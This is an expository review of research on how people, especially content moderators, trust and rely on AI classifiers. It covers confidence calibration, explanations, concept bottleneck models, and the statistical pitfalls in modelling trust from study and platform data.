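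In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) propose that people turn to AI because they distrust the human alternatives. They asked 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia whether they would consult an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in 30 situations, ranging from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge. In three situations where AI was the favourite, students who trusted people less were more likely to choose it. If some people were simply more trusting than others, those who trusted people more should also have tended to trust AI more.

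The models behind this finding predicted students' choices poorly. They scored between 0.54 and 0.63 at telling students who chose AI from those who didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their other published scores imply that about 81% of students chose AI in each of these situations, so always guessing "AI" would have been right more often than the models, which were right 61% to 71% of the time.

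The design also made some opposition between people and AI likely. Students could pick only one adviser, so those who distrusted adults, peers and priests had few options other than a machine, even if they didn't trust it much either. A moderator deciding whether to accept a classifier's flag doesn't face the same choice. The closest equivalent would be choosing between the classifier and a colleague's second opinion, and a moderator who thinks poorly of their colleagues might well prefer the classifier without trusting it much.

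## Confidence scores and explanations

A moderator's experience and general readiness to trust help predict how they will treat a classifier overall. To decide which of its flags to question, though, they need information about each case, which many systems provide as a confidence score, an explanation of the verdict, or both.

### What a confidence score means

A score of 80% on a flag means the classifier estimates an 80% chance that the flag is right. Researchers can check this only across many posts, because a single post either is harassment or isn't. Scores are calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts scored 80% are right, about 60% of those scored 60%, and so on. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time. Such a model is overconfident, as modern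 neural networks often are.

The expected calibration error is a common summary of how closely a classifier's confidence scores match its accuracy. Researchers group verdicts with similar scores, find the gap between each group's average score and its share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a classifier scores 50 posts at 70% and gets 35 right, then scores another 50 at 90% and gets 40 right. The gaps are 0 and 10 percentage points, so the error is 5 points.

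Nizri and colleagues trained a rain-forecasting network whose confidence scores had a calibration error of 8.9 points. They reduced it to 0.8 with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the frequency observed for similar scores in separate data, without reversing the scores' order. Accuracy barely changed, from 79.5% to 79.7%.

Even perfectly calibrated scores may not show which verdicts to doubt. A classifier that is right about 80 of 100 posts and scores each at 80% is calibrated, but a moderator with time to check 50 posts would have to pick them at random and would find about 10 of the 20 errors. Another classifier might score half of the posts at 98% and half at 62%. It would also be calibrated and 80% accurate, but checking the 50 low-scoring posts would reveal 19 of the 20 errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* uses the term "discrimination" for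 how well scores separate correct verdicts from errors, and describes datasets on which an AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

Calibrated scores are also different from calibrated trust, because a user can ignore well-calibrated scores or learn to discount badly calibrated ones.

### Why better-placed trust may not improve decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether confidence scores help people decide when to follow a model. Their 72 participants predicted whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, participants saw eight characteristics, such as age and occupation, and how many in ten people who shared each characteristic earned more than $50,000.

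After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more, each time making their own prediction and then choosing between it and the model's. Half of the participants saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar individuals. The researchers had checked that the scores were calibrated, and drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%.

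People who saw no scores switched to the model about equally often in every confidence band. Those who saw scores switched much more often when the score was above 80%, and the effect of showing scores differed significantly between bands (F(4, 256) = 15.8, p < 0.001). The same pattern appeared among the half of participants who could not see the model's prediction when deciding whether to hand it a case.

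Yet the scores did not make final decisions significantly more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and both tended to do worse on the same cases. A low score, such as 55%, was a good reason to doubt the model, but participants were often wrong on those cases too, and they were no more accurate than the model in any range of scores. When the score was high, both were usually right, so there were few disagreements that the score could help resolve.

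The possible gain was also small. The model was 10 percentage points more accurate than the participants, and that lead came entirely from cases where they disagreed. If participants switched to the model's answer in an extra 20% of those cases, without knowing who was right, they would gain 20% of the lead, or 2 points, which an experiment with 72 people could easily miss.

A low score helps users who know something that the classifier doesn't. If a moderator correctly judges 80% of posts in teenage slang, and their errors are unrelated to the classifier's, they should overrule a flag they disagree with if it is scored at 60%, but not if it is scored at 90%. Zhang and colleagues tried to give half of their participants this kind of advantage by removing marital status from the model those participants used. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the weaker model was 83% accurate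 in testing, compared with 84% for the full one.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Users are poor at noticing miscalibrated scores without feedback. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs with an AI that was always 70% accurate. Groups shown confidence scores averaging 60%, 70% and 80% adopted its advice 40%, 57% and 70% of the time, respectively. The advice raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when the scores were calibrated, but by only about 7 when they were too high or too low. Fewer than three in ten people shown miscalibrated scores recognised the problem. When the researchers told a second sample about the miscalibration and gave them feedback, most recognised it, but they trusted the AI less and made no better use of it.

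People can learn to adjust for consistently distorted confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's verdict and confidence score, asked whether the verdict was right, and told them the answer each time. Over 50 trials, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with overconfident scores and from 62% to 88% with underconfident ones. When high scores meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

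This was an unusually easy setting for learning. An ideal observer using the scores would have told right verdicts from wrong ones with 97% accuracy, and participants had no judgement of their own to weigh against the scores. A moderator who hears about a few appeals weeks later would learn much more slowly.

Miscalibrated scores can teach users more than calibrated ones. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with a 94% accurate model, and were then tested without it. Those who had seen the model's original scores, which were too cautious, gave better-calibrated estimates afterwards, while those who had seen corrected scores did not. Calibrated scores for such an accurate model are mostly close to certainty, and the novices were already too certain.

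### Correcting for how people read probabilities

Users may also misread a calibrated score. According to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. A standard formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability and γ sets the strength of the distortion. With γ = 0.71, the value that Nizri and colleagues took from a survey of Americans, people treat 90% as if it were 79%, and 10% as if it were 17%. The researchers therefore exaggerated the calibrated scores before displaying them. Their formula turns an 80% chance into about 94%, although an exact inverse would give 91%. The displayed numbers were deliberately no longer calibrated.

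In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts for 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Participants learned the outcome of every case and rated their trust in the system.

Calibration alone hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. Adding the correction significantly raised the correlation between decisions and predictions in both experiments. The trust people reported did not differ significantly between the versions, except that it was lowest for a control version whose predictions were unrelated to the outcomes.

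Nizri and colleagues suggest that people's decisions may reveal trust they find hard to put into words. But the correction also spread the scores out, which tends to strengthen their correlation with ratings even if nobody's trust has changed. The experiments also did not establish that following the scores more closely leads to better decisions.

### Confident accusations

A high confidence score may influence people less when the verdict accuses someone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge ten short accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, some of which contained lies. A fictitious AI, either 54% or 89% accurate, rated each account on a slider from certainly a lie to certainly true, and participants then rated it on an identical slider.

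When the AI called an account a lie, participants' ratings were on average 19 points more trusting of the account than the AI's on a 100-point scale, but when it called an account true, their ratings were only 5 points less trusting. The more confident the AI was that an account was a lie, the further participants' ratings were from its own. The researchers had expected high confidence to bring people's ratings closer to those of the accurate model.

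Participants also made the accurate model's judgements worse. The probability that a randomly chosen true account was rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie fell from 0.90 for the AI alone to 0.76 after participants changed its ratings.

The measure itself produces some of the apparent rejection. Someone who ignored the AI and rated every account at 60 would be 15 points away from a hesitant accusation at 45 and 55 points away from a confident one at 5. The researchers also assigned confidence at random, so confident verdicts were no more likely to be right than hesitant ones. It was therefore reasonable to discount the confidence, but not the accurate model's verdicts.

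Loconte and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar and overrate their own ability to spot lies. Participants who thought they were better than the AI tended to depart further from its judgments (a correlation of 0.34). Flagging a post as harassment also accuses someone, so moderators may hesitate too. Unlike these participants, however, moderators have to answer for the posts they leave up.

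### Explanations and their fidelity

An explanation gives reasons for a verdict, for example by highlighting the words in a post that contributed most to it. Its fidelity is how accurately it represents what the classifier did. An explanation can be plausible even if its fidelity is low, and when the classifier relies on odd patterns, a faithful explanation can look absurd.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested explanation fidelity in a task similar to content moderation. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's verdicts. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Some participants saw highlights on four words that had driven each verdict, some saw highlights on four random words, and some saw no highlights. To check fidelity, the researchers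 ran the classifiers on the highlighted words alone. The verdict stayed the same at least 97% of the time with the faithful highlights, compared with 72% to 77% with the random ones.

The 286 participants who passed the checks reported these average levels of trust on a five-point scale:

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
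| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. Random highlights significantly reduced trust in the 76% accurate classifier, while faithful ones did not. Both kinds seemed to lower trust in the most accurate classifier, but that evidence is weaker because the gap was 0.3 points and each group had only about 32 people.

When the 97% accurate classifier was wrong but participants had initially been right, those who saw faithful highlights changed to the wrong answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who saw none. Faithful explanations thus went with lower stated trust but more over-reliance. A classifier this accurate makes at most about one error in 15 tweets, so these percentages depend on very few decisions per person.

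Zhang and colleagues also tried explanations in their income task, using bars to show how far each fact pushed the prediction towards high or low income. People switched to the model's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence, as they did with no information. Only nine people saw the bars, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. But the bars may really not have helped, because users had to add them up to see that a prediction was a close call, and the largest bar was often marital status, which looks like a sensible reason whether or not the prediction is right.

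### Showing the concepts behind a verdict

A concept bottleneck model makes decisions that are easier for users to check. It first detects concepts that people understand, such as a striped chest on a bird, and then bases its decision only on them. A user who sees that the model has missed the stripes can correct that concept and get a new decision.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such models on 705 people. In one study, participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart by visible features. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right, and received no feedback. The table shows how often their decisions were correct:

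| | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and concepts | Verdict and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Showing concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy over showing the verdict alone. On emails the model misjudged, however, people who saw concepts they could not edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the verdict (p = 0.047). But for sparrows the model misjudged, the overall averages imply that people who saw uneditable concepts were right only about half the time, roughly the same as with the verdict alone.

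Editing concepts seemed to help with sparrows. Participants changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right, so they were mostly correcting real mistakes. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the verdict-only group's (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to edit may have been more motivated, but note that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, where the concepts were more subjective.

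Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups in either study. However, people who edited concepts were less inclined than the verdict-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Finding the model's mistakes may have lowered their opinion of it while helping them use it.

### Which outputs to doubt

Confidence scores and explanations help users judge which outputs to doubt only if users then accept more correct outputs, reject more incorrect ones, or both. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lai and Tan in which explanations made people accept an AI's verdicts more often, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Decisions still improved because the AI was 87% accurate, while people working alone were only 51% accurate. The same general increase in trust would not have improved decisions if the classifier had been no more accurate than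 its users.

Users' own impressions are a poor guide to whether confidence scores and explanations help them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident than the AI's prediction alone (3.81 against 3.61, p = 0.010), but no more accurate. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of displaying the classifier's confidence on 74 people. Only 7% preferred the version without a confidence display, but the displays did not raise trust overall or make it depend more on whether the label was right.

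A confidence score is most useful when it separates right outputs from wrong ones and the user knows something that the classifier doesn't. An explanation is most useful when it contains a claim that the user can check against the case, such as that a bird's chest is striped. Highlighting an insult gives a moderator little to check when the same word could appear in a friendly joke.

Information about the classifier can also interfere with the judgement that users need to catch its mistakes. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), 149 people predicted whether a classifier would label images as related to baseball. Some also saw the four images that the classifier treated as most similar to each one. In the last round, this group predicted the classifier's output correctly for an average of 14.3 of 20 images, compared with 12.8 for the others. Someone who assumed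 that the classifier was always right would have scored 14. The group's own accuracy at recognising baseball fell from 99% to 93%, while the others' stayed at about 98%.

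## Finding the predictors of trust in study data

Most of the experiments described so far varied one or two influences on trust, such as stated accuracy or the severity of an error, and held the rest constant. In a platform's own records, several influences often change together. Moderators who work with a more accurate classifier usually agree with it more often too, and supervisors may send the hardest posts to the most experienced staff. To estimate how much each influence contributes, researchers therefore fit a regression to all the decisions at once. The results are easy to misread, and researchers can't answer some of their questions with such data.

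### Building the model

Suppose a platform has records of many moderators who each judged many posts, saw the classifier's output and then made a final decision. It wants to predict whether moderator i follows the output on post j. A model that added percentage points for each influence could end up predicting 105%, so statisticians work with odds. The odds are the probability that the moderator follows the output divided by the probability that they don't, so a probability of 80% means odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is 0 when the probability is 50% and has no upper or lower limit. The model is

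log-odds that person i follows the output on case j = intercept + b₁ × observed accuracy + b₂ × earlier agreement + b₃ × experience + person i's term + case j's term

Observed accuracy and earlier agreement cover only the posts that the moderator has already judged. A researcher could replace observed accuracy with a running count that gives errors extra weight, as some models of trust updating do. The table builds up one prediction from invented coefficients:

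| | Added | Total log-odds | Probability of following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average moderator and average post | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Observed accuracy 10 points above average | +0.69 | 1.09 | 75% |
| Earlier agreement 10 points above average | +0.20 | 1.29 | 78% |
| Five years more experience than average | −0.10 | 1.19 | 77% |
| A moderator who follows outputs more than most | +0.50 | 1.69 | 84% |
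| A post on which few people accept the output | −0.90 | 0.79 | 69% |

A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the odds, because e^0.69 is about 2. Someone with a 50% chance of following the output has odds of 1, and doubling them to 2 raises the chance to 2/3, or 67%. The same coefficient raises an 80% chance to 89%, and a 95% chance to only 97%. An odds ratio of 2 therefore doesn't mean "twice as likely", and readers can learn little from it about behaviour unless they also know the starting probability.

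### Terms for people and for cases

The term for each person, called a random intercept, accounts for one moderator's decisions being related. The model assumes that these terms follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates the curve's width. Each post needs a term for the same reason, since many moderators judge it. Statisticians call this arrangement crossed. In an example from psyTeachR's *Linear mixed-effects models with crossed random factors*, an open textbook chapter, four people respond to the same 12 stimuli, giving 48 rows, one for each pairing of person and stimulus.

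A random slope lets a predictor's effect differ from person to person. One moderator may follow the classifier much more after seeing it perform accurately, while another hardly reacts. The statistical model estimates the average effect of accuracy and how much that effect varies between people.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants each judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high, with an AI's verdict in view. They predicted whether each of the 3,840 final decisions was correct, using a model with crossed random intercepts for participants and car listings. The standard deviation of the intercepts was 0.929 for listings and practically zero for participants. Someone with an even chance of judging an average listing correctly would have a 72% chance on a listing one standard deviation easier.

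People may still have differed in how much they relied on the AI. The AI was right 75% of the time, so following it 10 percentage points more often, regardless of whether it was right, would change a person's accuracy by only 5 points. Each person's score was based on 16 decisions, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points, more than twice that difference. Modeling whether people followed the AI, rather than whether they were correct, might well have revealed differences between them.

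### Models for rating scales

Trust ratings need a slightly different model. An ordinary regression treats the step from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though respondents may not see it that way. An ordinal model assumes only that the categories are in order. It places thresholds along a continuous scale:

log-odds that the answer is above category k = sum of the influences − threshold k

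Bogani and colleagues used a model of this kind, with random intercepts for participants and items, to analyse ratings. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, used one to analyse choices. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students in Milan, saw an AI's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each answer, participants rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 4, then said whether, on a similar task, they would reject its help, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully.

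The two thresholds were 11.44 and 19.90, or 8.46 apart, so someone with an even chance of accepting the AI's help in some form had about a 0.02% chance of delegating fully. One extra point of trust, compared with that person's average, added 2.71 to the log-odds. This raised the chance of accepting help from 50% to 94%, and the chance of full delegation from 0.02% to 0.3%. The model applies the same coefficient at both thresholds. Researchers should check this assumption, because trust might affect willingness to accept help more than willingness to stop checking.

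### Differences between people and changes within a person

A correlation between trust and reliance can mean that more trusting people rely more on AI, or that each person relies more on it when they trust it more. The second, within-person relationship is the relevant one for a platform that wants to know whether raising its moderators' trust would change their behaviour. Rights (2019) explains in *On the common but problematic specification of conflated random slopes* that a model that doesn't separate the two relationships produces a blend with no clear interpretation.

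To separate differences within a person from differences between people, researchers replace each trust rating with two predictors, the person's average rating and the rating minus that average. Chiatti and colleagues did this and found that when a person's trust rating was one point higher, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). When one person's average rating was one point higher than another's, their odds were 80 times as high (28 to 231).

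These ratios look large partly because the participants differed so much in ways the model couldn't explain. The standard deviation of their random intercepts was 4.37, so someone one standard deviation above the average had 79 times the odds of an average person with the same trust. The ratio of 15 applies to one individual, and by a standard approximation, the ratio for the whole group is only about 2.7. People reported high trust (3 or 4) after 217 answers but still chose to verify or reject 172 of them.

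Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of stable traits, such as personality or a habit of giving high ratings, but not of things that change from task to task. An easy video could raise both trust and willingness to delegate, and because people answered the two questions one after the other, one answer could have influenced the other. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested whether the trust people reported after one problem predicted whether they would switch to the AI's answer the next time they disagreed with it. The later switch can't have caused the earlier rating, although a run of easy problems might still affect both.

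Some predictors, such as years of experience and personality, don't change during a short experiment, so researchers can study how they relate to trust only by comparing different people.

### Eleven people and 858 ratings

*Investigating Trust in Human-Machine Learning Collaboration* (Tutul, Nirjhar and Chaspari, 2021) studied personality using many ratings from few people. Psychology students listened to recordings of people speaking in public and rated how anxious each speaker sounded, from 1 to 5. Before rating a recording, they saw an AI's estimate and a chart of how much it depended on the speaker's pauses, loudness and two measures of unsteadiness in the voice, jitter and shimmer. The AI's estimates correlated only weakly (0.26) with an expert's ratings, which the study treated as the truth.

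The students rated 82 files, including four repeats to check their consistency. The researchers excluded one student whose repeat ratings differed too much. That left 11 annotators and 78 different recordings, or 858 ratings. For each characteristic of the annotators, they fitted the model

rating = intercept + a × AI's estimate + b × characteristic + c × (AI's estimate × characteristic) + annotator's term

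The coefficient c shows whether the ratings of annotators with more of the characteristic followed the AI's estimates more closely. The researchers treated this as a sign of trust. They fitted the same model with the expert's ratings in place of the AI's estimates, and obtained these values of c:

| Annotators' characteristic | With the AI's estimates | With the expert's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 0.76 (p = 0.006) | −0.18 (p = 0.50) |
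| Agreeableness | 0.41 (p = 0.28) | 0.86 (p = 0.020) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 (p = 0.31) | 0.74 (p = 0.068) |
| Experience in coding behaviour | 0.06 (p = 0.80) | 0.54 (p = 0.015) |

Tutul and colleagues concluded that more open people trusted the AI more. If they rescaled each input to run from 0 to 1, as the size of the coefficients suggests, the most open annotator's ratings rose about twice as steeply with the AI's estimates as the least open annotator's did (slopes of 1.56 and 0.80).

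The 858 ratings make this result look more certain than it is, because only 11 people supplied them. Suppose that annotators' true tendencies vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each rating adds random error with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the group's average is then

√[(0.5² + 1² / recordings per person) / people]

With 11 people and 78 recordings each, this is 0.155. With infinitely many recordings it would fall only to 0.151, because more recordings measure the same 11 people more precisely but don't add people with different personalities. With 44 people and 20 recordings each, about the same number of ratings, it would be 0.083.

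In effect, a test of openness compares 11 openness scores with 11 tendencies to follow the AI. With 11 people, a correlation has to exceed 0.60 to be statistically significant, and the true correlation would have to be about 0.76 for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Personality effects on trust are rarely close to that large. The comparison for coding experience is even weaker, because only three of the 11 annotators had any.

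The model also had no random slope for the AI's estimate, so only openness could explain why some annotators followed the AI more closely than others. *Why You Should Always Include a Random Slope for the Lower-Level Variable* (Heisig and Schaeffer, 2019) re-estimated 30 comparable interactions in survey data from 28 countries. Adding the missing slope reduced their test statistics by an average of 42%. If the test statistic for openness shrank by as much, its p-value would rise from 0.006 to about 0.11.

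Tutul and colleagues also found that annotators followed the AI more when it had given more weight to pauses (p = 0.001) and less when it had given more weight to loudness (p < 0.001). The relevant sample here is the 78 recordings, which came from 55 speakers. The statistical model had no term for recording or speaker, so these p-values are probably too small as well. However, the annotators' comments support the loudness result, because seven of the 11 thought loudness depended on how close the microphone was, not on how nervous the speaker was.

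### The follow-up

*Investigating Trust in Human-AI Collaboration for a Speech-Based Data Analytics Task* (Tutul, Nirjhar and Chaspari, 2024) is a longer analysis than the 2021 paper. It also covers 11 annotators, and the averages and standard deviations of their openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness are identical to those in the earlier paper. The two papers almost certainly describe the same people, so the 2024 results are not independent confirmation of the 2021 results.

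The 11 annotators had rated their trust in the AI after each of eight batches of recordings, 88 ratings in all. The new model predicted these ratings from time, how far the annotator's anxiety ratings were from the AI's estimates, five characteristics of the annotators, and the interaction of each characteristic with time, which makes 12 coefficients besides the intercept. Agreeable people and those with a high propensity to trust machines seemed to start with more trust, and conscientious people with less, but none of these three differences was significant. The same three characteristics were significantly associated with how trust changed over time (p < 0.05). Openness, the one trait linked to following the AI in 2021, wasn't in the model. With five characteristics and only 11 people, one or two unusual annotators could produce any of these patterns.

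The follow-up also reports that trust increased over time and dipped when the AI made an error. For this analysis, Tutul and colleagues defined trust on each recording as 1 divided by the difference between the annotator's rating and the AI's estimate. Recordings where the two nearly match therefore dominate the measure. An annotator who answers 3 has a trust of 10 if the AI's estimate was 2.9 and 100 if it was 2.99.

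The dip would appear even if trust never changed. An annotator who ignores the AI but is moderately good at hearing anxiety will tend to give ratings near the truth, so their ratings will be further from the AI's estimates on the recordings where the AI was wrong. The published procedure has no step where annotators learned the expert's ratings, so they may not have known when the AI was wrong.

Before fitting this model, the researchers removed 66 of the 902 ratings as outliers, in which trust was unusually high or low relative to the AI's accuracy on that recording. These ratings most contradicted the idea that trust follows accuracy, so removing them would make the link look stronger.

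### Agreement is tied to correctness

In a task with two categories, researchers can't treat agreement as a separate influence alongside the correctness of the user and the classifier. For a given case, let H be 1 if the user's own judgement is right and 0 if it is wrong, let C be the same for the classifier, and let A be 1 if the two agree. Then

A = 1 − H − C + 2HC

| | Classifier right (C = 1) | Classifier wrong (C = 0) |
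|---|---|---|
| User right (H = 1) | 1 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| User wrong (H = 0) | 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |

H and C together determine A. A regression that includes H, C and their product HC therefore can't also estimate a coefficient for A, and most software will drop one of the four terms. A regression with only H, C and A will run, but its coefficient for A is half the coefficient HC would have if HC replaced A. It measures the effect of agreement only if the user's correctness and the classifier's don't combine to affect trust in some other way.

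In the 2021 experiment by Yang and colleagues on image recognition, a correct recommendation from the decision aid raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong. People may have gained trust because the aid disagreed with them and was right, or because it saved them from a mistake. Both explanations fit the same cases, so no regression can separate them.

Over a series of cases, agreement is less tightly tied to accuracy. If the user and the classifier are each right 70% of the time, they can agree on anything from 40% of cases, when their errors never coincide, to 100%, when their errors are the same. Lu and Yin used this to vary agreement while keeping accuracy constant. In ordinary records, where nobody has arranged the errors, agreement and accuracy mostly rise together. With three or more categories, the identity no longer holds, because the user and the classifier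 can both be wrong and still disagree.

### Agreement measured too late

Agreement between the user and the AI can help explain reliance only if researchers measure it before the user sees the AI's output. Agreement measured afterwards is itself a measure of reliance. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) explicitly uses it that way, with a mixed-effects model that predicts whether people's final classifications are consistent with the AI's advice. Problems arise when researchers treat this later agreement as a cause of trust or as proof of the AI's influence.

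Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, asked cancer specialists to choose radiotherapy doses, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Nine clinicians each assessed eight patients with lung cancer, and eight clinicians each assessed nine patients with liver cancer. They rated their trust in each recommendation from 0 to 5. Higher trust went with final doses closer to the AI's, with a correlation of 0.59 for the lung patients and 0.70 for the liver patients.

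These correlations can't show whether trust led clinicians to follow the AI. A clinician who had already chosen the AI's dose would show perfect agreement without changing their decision, and might well trust a recommendation that matched their own. Niraula and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's influence can't be judged from such cases. The p-values were also calculated as if the 72 decisions in each set were independent, although no more than nine clinicians made them.

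The correlation for lung patients rose to 0.69 when the researchers left out two clinicians who never changed a dose. One of those two had given every recommendation the highest trust rating. Leaving people out because they didn't respond to the AI makes trust and behaviour look more closely related than they are.

Niraula and colleagues also found that clinicians changed their dose more when it had been further from the AI's (correlations of 0.53 and 0.60). But the change is the final dose minus the first dose, and the distance is the AI's dose minus the first dose, so the correlation would be 0.5 even if the three doses were unrelated random numbers with equal spread. The clinicians weren't choosing at random, as they kept about half of their doses and mostly moved towards the AI's when they changed one. The AI probably did influence them, but the correlation is a poor measure of how much.

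People might also have changed their minds on a second look without any AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that trainee radiologists changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output, and their grading in 9.7%. According to the paper, no comparison group read the images twice without the AI, so repetition may explain some of the added confidence.

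How close people's final choices are to an AI's advice depends mostly on how close their first choices were. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio before and after receiving an AI's recommendation. Someone whose first choice was one unit further from the recommendation made a final choice 0.925 units further from it.

### Easy cases

An easy post raises agreement, because the moderator and the classifier both tend to get it right, and it may raise trust as well, because the flag looks obviously correct. The two can then be correlated even if agreement has no effect. In this invented example, moderators trust 80% of flags on easy posts and 40% on hard ones, whether or not they agree with them:

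| | Agreements | Trusted flags among them | Disagreements | Trusted flags among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy posts | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| 100 hard posts | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| All posts | 140 | 92 (66%) | 60 | 28 (47%) |

The 19-percentage-point difference in the bottom row is not a reliable estimate of how much agreement raises trust, because difficulty affects both agreement and trust. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

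A random intercept for each post does not fully solve this problem, because the method relies on the intercepts being unrelated to the other predictors, but easy posts have both higher intercepts and more agreement. Researchers can add each post's average agreement across moderators as another predictor, which separates differences between posts from differences within them. They can also have other people judge the posts without the classifier to measure difficulty directly.

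Mishra and colleagues avoided a similar problem through their choice of cases. Their AI judged each car listing from its photographs and from its technical data before giving an overall verdict. In most systems, a verdict is more likely to be right when such partial judgements agree. The researchers chose listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its partial judgements agreed. When participants could see the partial judgements, they followed the AI's correct verdicts more often (75% against 70%), but also its wrong ones (64% against 58%). The increase came from listings where the partial judgements agreed, and greater accuracy on those listings can't explain it.

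The order of cases can be a confounder too. Participants in the study by Chiatti and colleagues became more willing to delegate with each task (odds ratio 1.22). But 31 of the 56 saw the videos in the same order, so for them the effect of doing a later task can't be separated from the effect of the video shown in it. After the researchers added a term for each video, the odds ratio was 1.24 and only just significant (p = 0.048). That estimate relies on the 25 people who saw the videos in random order.

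Measuring a predictor's importance doesn't solve confounding either. *Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities* (Alruwaili, Alasmari and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 400 people and used a machine-learning model to rank five predictors of trust. Familiarity with AI ranked first, with 32.4% of the total importance, and the paper suggests that guided practice would probably raise trust. But people who already trust AI may become familiar with it by using it more, and the paper acknowledges that a survey taken at one time can't show which comes first.

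### Controlling for a consequence

Researchers adjust for confounders to remove bias, but they can introduce bias by adjusting for a variable that the treatment has changed. Suppose that 10 extra points of observed accuracy raise perceived accuracy by 6 points, and that each point of perceived accuracy adds 0.05 to trust on a seven-point scale. The same 10 points also add 0.10 to trust in another way, perhaps by making the work more pleasant. The total effect is 6 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.40. In a regression that includes perceived accuracy, the estimated effect of those 10 points would be only 0.10, and a reader who mistook this for the total effect would greatly underestimate how much accuracy matters.

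Perceived accuracy is a mediator, a step between cause and effect, so holding it constant may make even the 0.10 wrong. Suppose half of a group of moderators see a classifier get 90% of posts right and the other half see one get 50% right. Among those who believe their classifier is 70% accurate, the people who saw 90% are underrating it and the people who saw 50% are overrating it. A regression that holds perceived accuracy constant therefore compares sceptics who saw the better classifier with enthusiasts who saw the worse one. This could even make a more accurate classifier appear to lower trust.

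The delegation study has this problem. Some participants saw an editable diagram of the events in the video along with the AI's answer. Chiatti and colleagues estimated that the diagram multiplied the odds of stronger delegation by 81 (confidence interval 21 to 313), a result they call exploratory. Their model adjusted for the trust people reported after seeing the diagram, so the estimate excludes any effect the diagram had through trust. The model also compared people with and without the diagram who had ended up trusting the AI equally.

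### Selecting people after the treatment

Dropping people from the analysis can cause the same bias as adjusting for a mediator. Suppose a platform randomly gives 100 moderators a good classifier and 100 a bad one, then surveys those who are still using it a month later. If 40 people have switched off the bad classifier, the remaining 60 are its most trusting users, and the survey will understate how much the bad classifier damaged trust.

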